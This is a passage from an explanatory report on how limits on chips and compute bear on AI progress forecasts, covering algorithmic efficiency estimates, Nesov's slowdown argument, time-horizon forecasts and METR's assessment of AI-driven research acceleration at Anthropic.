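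Carey also predicted a slowdown, as did Lohn and Musser, and they were right. They could be right without identifying the bottleneck correctly, because compute growing tenfold a year would soon have cost more than any plausible budget. Riché predicted a slowdown from a much lower growth rate, which companies could sustain for longer by spending more and building faster.

These cases aren't a random sample, so they can't show how often either kind of forecast succeeds. They are forecasts that people remembered or argued about, and Patel and colleagues chose Musk's and the IEA's figures because they thought those figures were wrong. Epoch AI also supplied most of the data used to check the forecasts, including its own.

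Most of the forecasts also cover the same investment boom. Spending on AI rose much faster from 2023 to 2026 than most people expected. This helped companies get past shortages and made low estimates of chips and electricity look bad. If investors had lost interest in 2024, Riché's slowdown might have happened for a reason he didn't give, and the SemiAnalysis forecast of 40 GW would have been too high.

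## What a compute limit says about AI progress

A chip estimate might show that the largest training run of 2029 can use 100 times as much compute as today's. Predicting how much better the resulting model will be is less reliable. Capability has no fixed unit comparable to those for chips, watts and FLOP, figures that companies sometimes disclose, and developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of compute.

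The record for training compute in Epoch AI's data has barely risen since early 2025, yet models have improved faster. On three of the four capability measures that Epoch AI checked for an acceleration, reasoning models improved roughly two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth showed no acceleration. A forecast based only on the size of training runs would have missed the faster improvement.

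### Effective compute

Forecasters combine the two sources of progress into one quantity, effective compute:

effective compute = physical compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency

If developers need a third as much compute as before to train an equally capable model, efficiency has tripled. A developer who also uses five times as much physical compute has 15 times the effective compute.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a more exact definition in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). It measures how much more compute the developers of an earlier model would have needed to match a later one, given the algorithms of their own time and about three months to adapt to the larger scale.

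The simplest way to measure efficiency is to compare models of different ages. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scores much higher on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From comparisons like this, Epoch AI calculates that efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year.

The method can give absurd answers when applied to only a few models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the compute. If that rate continued for a year, the compute needed for the same performance would fall by a factor of 5^12, or about 244 million.

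The other method fits a statistical curve relating capability, compute and release date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports gains of 4- to 5-fold a year for two families of Llama models, with intervals reaching up to 10-fold. Central estimates in the studies Epoch AI collected range from about 3- to 20-fold a year. One Epoch AI researcher's best guess is 10-fold, with an 80% interval of 2- to 50-fold.

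### Disputes over the efficiency gains

Some of these models assume that all developers are equally efficient at any given time. If the developers with the most compute also have the best algorithms and data, the calculation can attribute the effect of compute to algorithms and data, or the reverse. Parker Whitfill of MIT has argued that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one published estimate.

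In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues challenged an estimate that efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from small language models and measured how much more compute the models then needed. The improvements they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and others from the literature accounted for less than another tenfold gain.

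Most of the rest seems to come from the switch from the LSTM, an older design, to the transformer, which modern language models use, and from the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size and data. Both changes help more at larger scales. In the experiments, the transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3e16. Gundlach and colleagues attribute 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale, to these two changes.

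If this is right, developers achieved much of their efficiency gains by using more compute, and those gains would slow if growth in compute slowed. But the experiments used models with fewer than 30 million parameters, and the conclusion depends on extending the curves to runs at least 100,000 times as large. Epoch AI also points out that models improved during a year when training compute hardly grew. Better training data explains that improvement more easily than larger scale does.

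### If chip growth halves

Suppose a developer's compute grows 2.5-fold a year, in line with recent chip sales, and efficiency improves threefold. Then chip growth halves, so that compute takes two years to grow 2.5-fold instead of one. That is about 1.6-fold a year. The time until effective compute has grown 1,000-fold is:

years = ln(1,000) ÷ ln(yearly compute growth × yearly efficiency gain)

| Case | Efficiency starts at 3× a year | Efficiency starts at 10× a year |
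|---|---|---|
| Chips keep growing 2.5× a year | 3.4 years | 2.1 years |
| Chip growth halves, efficiency gains continue | 4.4 years | 2.5 years |
| Chip growth and efficiency growth both halve | 6.9 years | 4.3 years |

The slowdown in compute growth delays AI progress by a year or less if efficiency gains continue, but progress takes twice as long if those gains depend on compute. Even with a perfect forecast of chip production, we wouldn't know which will happen.

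### Nesov's argument for a slowdown after 2028

In 2025 Nesov argued that the growth of training compute would slow sharply after about 2028 unless AI had become a transformative commercial success by then. He didn't particularly expect AI to fall short of that, but he couldn't rule it out. His argument has four premises.

The first is that funding can't keep growing at its current pace. He put the cost of OpenAI's Abilene site at $22–28 billion in 2026, and the cost of the largest training system was rising 2.35-fold a year:

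2028: $25 billion × 2.35² ≈ $140 billion

2030: $140 billion × 2.35² ≈ $770 billion

Nesov thought a $140 billion system was barely plausible and a $770 billion one wasn't, unless AI became far more capable. He based his estimate of what AI could earn without such improvement on the largest technology companies, at around $100 billion a year. AI revenue has since grown quickly. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and was reportedly approaching $45 billion by May. This growth makes a $140 billion system easier to finance, but a $770 billion one would still need several times as much revenue.

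The second premise is that better chips can't replace growing budgets. Computing power per dollar improves only about 1.4-fold a year, whereas the largest training systems had been growing 3.55-fold:

3.55^6 ≈ 2,000, the growth from 2022 to 2028

1.4^22.6 ≈ 2,000, the same growth again by about 2050

One reply was that Nvidia's profit margins would fall, so the same money would buy more chips. Nesov calculated that this would save less than three years. Another commenter estimated that chip production would grow 1.3-fold a year and chip efficiency 1.2-fold, for combined growth of about 1.56-fold. Nesov agreed that this was reasonable and moved the date to about 2045. A third commenter thought even 1.4-fold might be too optimistic, because chip designers' research budgets would stop growing too.

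The third premise is a shortage of text. Mixture-of-experts models save compute but need more data for each active parameter. Nesov estimated that a very sparse model might need 240 tokens per active parameter, so a run of 5e28 FLOP would need about 1,400 trillion tokens. A developer with 100 trillion good tokens would have to use each one 14 times. In experiments, repeating text about five times worked nearly as well as using new text, and repeating it up to 15 times still helped somewhat. One reader objected that those experiments used much smaller datasets, and that a very large dataset already repeats the same facts in different words.

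The last premise is that reinforcement learning might not make up the difference. In one study, models with this training did better than the original models when both had only a few attempts at each problem. With more attempts, the original models overtook them, somewhere between 8 and 400 depending on the test. That suggests the training made existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones.

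A commenter replied that this could be enough, because a developer could collect the model's rare successes in subjects where a program can check the answers, train a new model on them, and repeat the process. Reasoning models have also improved faster, which is further evidence against the pessimistic view, and this premise now looks weaker than the ones about money and chips.

### Progress without faster chip growth

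Epoch AI sees no reason for progress to hit a "wall" in 2029, even if frontier developers' compute is growing more slowly by then. Companies could keep doing research and training new models with a fixed amount of compute.

The compute wouldn't be fixed at first, either. Suppose companies' purchases of computing power had been growing 2.5-fold a year when their spending levelled off. If computing power per dollar kept improving 1.4-fold a year and the old chips kept running, their total computing power would still grow 1.8-fold in the first year and almost fivefold over three years, compared with almost 16-fold without the slowdown. Nesov's rate of 1.4-fold applies to successive systems that cost the same, so it understates how fast a company's whole stock would grow in those first years.

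### Compute in forecasts of advanced AI

The best-known forecast of this kind is Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report. Cotra used comparisons with biology, such as the computing power of the human brain, to estimate the compute needed to train a transformative AI model. She then estimated when someone could afford that much, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and better algorithms. Her median date was around 2050.

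Epoch AI cites the writer Scott Alexander's argument that Cotra's earlier estimate may have been more than a decade too late because she underestimated efficiency gains. Her more recent estimate is probably in the 2030s.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, used a measure of capability instead of a biological comparison. METR's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a person, that an AI agent completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that better algorithms come from experiments, and that compute is what limits those experiments. It follows that:

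future horizon growth = future compute growth × (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth)

If compute growth halves, the horizon therefore doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. They used OpenAI's spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, and found that AI would reach one-month tasks in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay was seven years.

They tested one part of the model on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, whose members differ in compute but share the same algorithms. The horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, though it levelled off somewhat for the largest language models. The test doesn't cover the most important assumption, that research labour isn't a constraint. The model therefore excludes the possibility that AI researchers could speed up progress without more compute.

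The dates in these forecasts depend more on the rate of efficiency gains than on any other growth rate. In the earlier example, 1,000-fold growth is 4.3 years away if efficiency improves 2-fold a year and 1.4 years away if it improves 50-fold, the two ends of the Epoch AI researcher's range. Raising compute growth from 1.6-fold to 3.3-fold a year shortens the wait only from 4.4 to 3 years, as long as efficiency gains don't depend on compute.

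The amount of effective compute that advanced AI needs could matter even more. Each extra factor of ten adds 1.1 years in that example, so if advanced AI needs a billionfold increase instead of a thousandfold one, it would take almost seven years longer. Epoch AI acknowledges that nobody knows how much more scaling general intelligence would take, or whether scaling would be enough. Compute trends are more useful for predicting progress on tasks where models are already improving.

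### METR's assessment of Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published evidence that AI progress can speed up without faster growth in training compute. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and it was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. METR tentatively estimated that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026).

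The size of the speed-up is uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the old pace, and Lorica notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's cautions that the benchmarks may exaggerate real improvement because they cover tasks that are easy to check, and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the conclusion properly.

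Even so, the finding is a serious problem for forecasts based on chip counts alone. Suppose effective compute had been growing 15-fold a year, from fivefold growth in compute and threefold gains in efficiency. If benchmark scores rise with the logarithm of effective compute, they would rise twice as fast only if effective compute grew 15² = 225-fold a year. With compute still growing fivefold, efficiency would have to improve 45-fold a year. Even for scores to rise 1.4 times as fast, efficiency would have to improve about ninefold a year. A forecaster who had counted every chip correctly but assumed efficiency would keep tripling each year would have expected about half the progress METR measured.

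### Experiments also need chips

METR ruled out faster growth in the compute for training, but researchers also use chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that if AI made researchers more productive, Anthropic would have had good reason to give them more chips for experiments. He uses a model in which both inputs matter:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

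If R&D compute stayed the same, labour would have to rise 3.5-fold to double the pace. If labour and compute both doubled, the pace would also double, but labour would account for only 55% of the gain. Multiplying METR's 80% by that share gives AI a 44% share. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest model made them work up to 12 times as fast. As a rough check, the formula implies that a 12-fold rise in labour would make research almost four times as fast even without extra compute, which is about twice the acceleration METR found. METR considered the polls very weak evidence.

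Under this model, a chip shortage would slow research but not stop it. Halving R&D compute would cut the pace of research by 27%, and 76% more labour would make up the loss. AI could supply that labour, but the formula may overstate how easily labour can replace compute. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas look good at small scale but fail at large scale. Identifying those ideas requires large experiments, however many researchers there are.

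METR saw no major bottleneck in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident in this. Over longer periods, the compute available for all of a developer's research may be a better guide to progress than the size of its largest training run. Outsiders rarely know how companies divide their chips between research and their largest training runs. Anthropic proposed in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI companies track how they allocate compute, and published a snapshot of its own figures.
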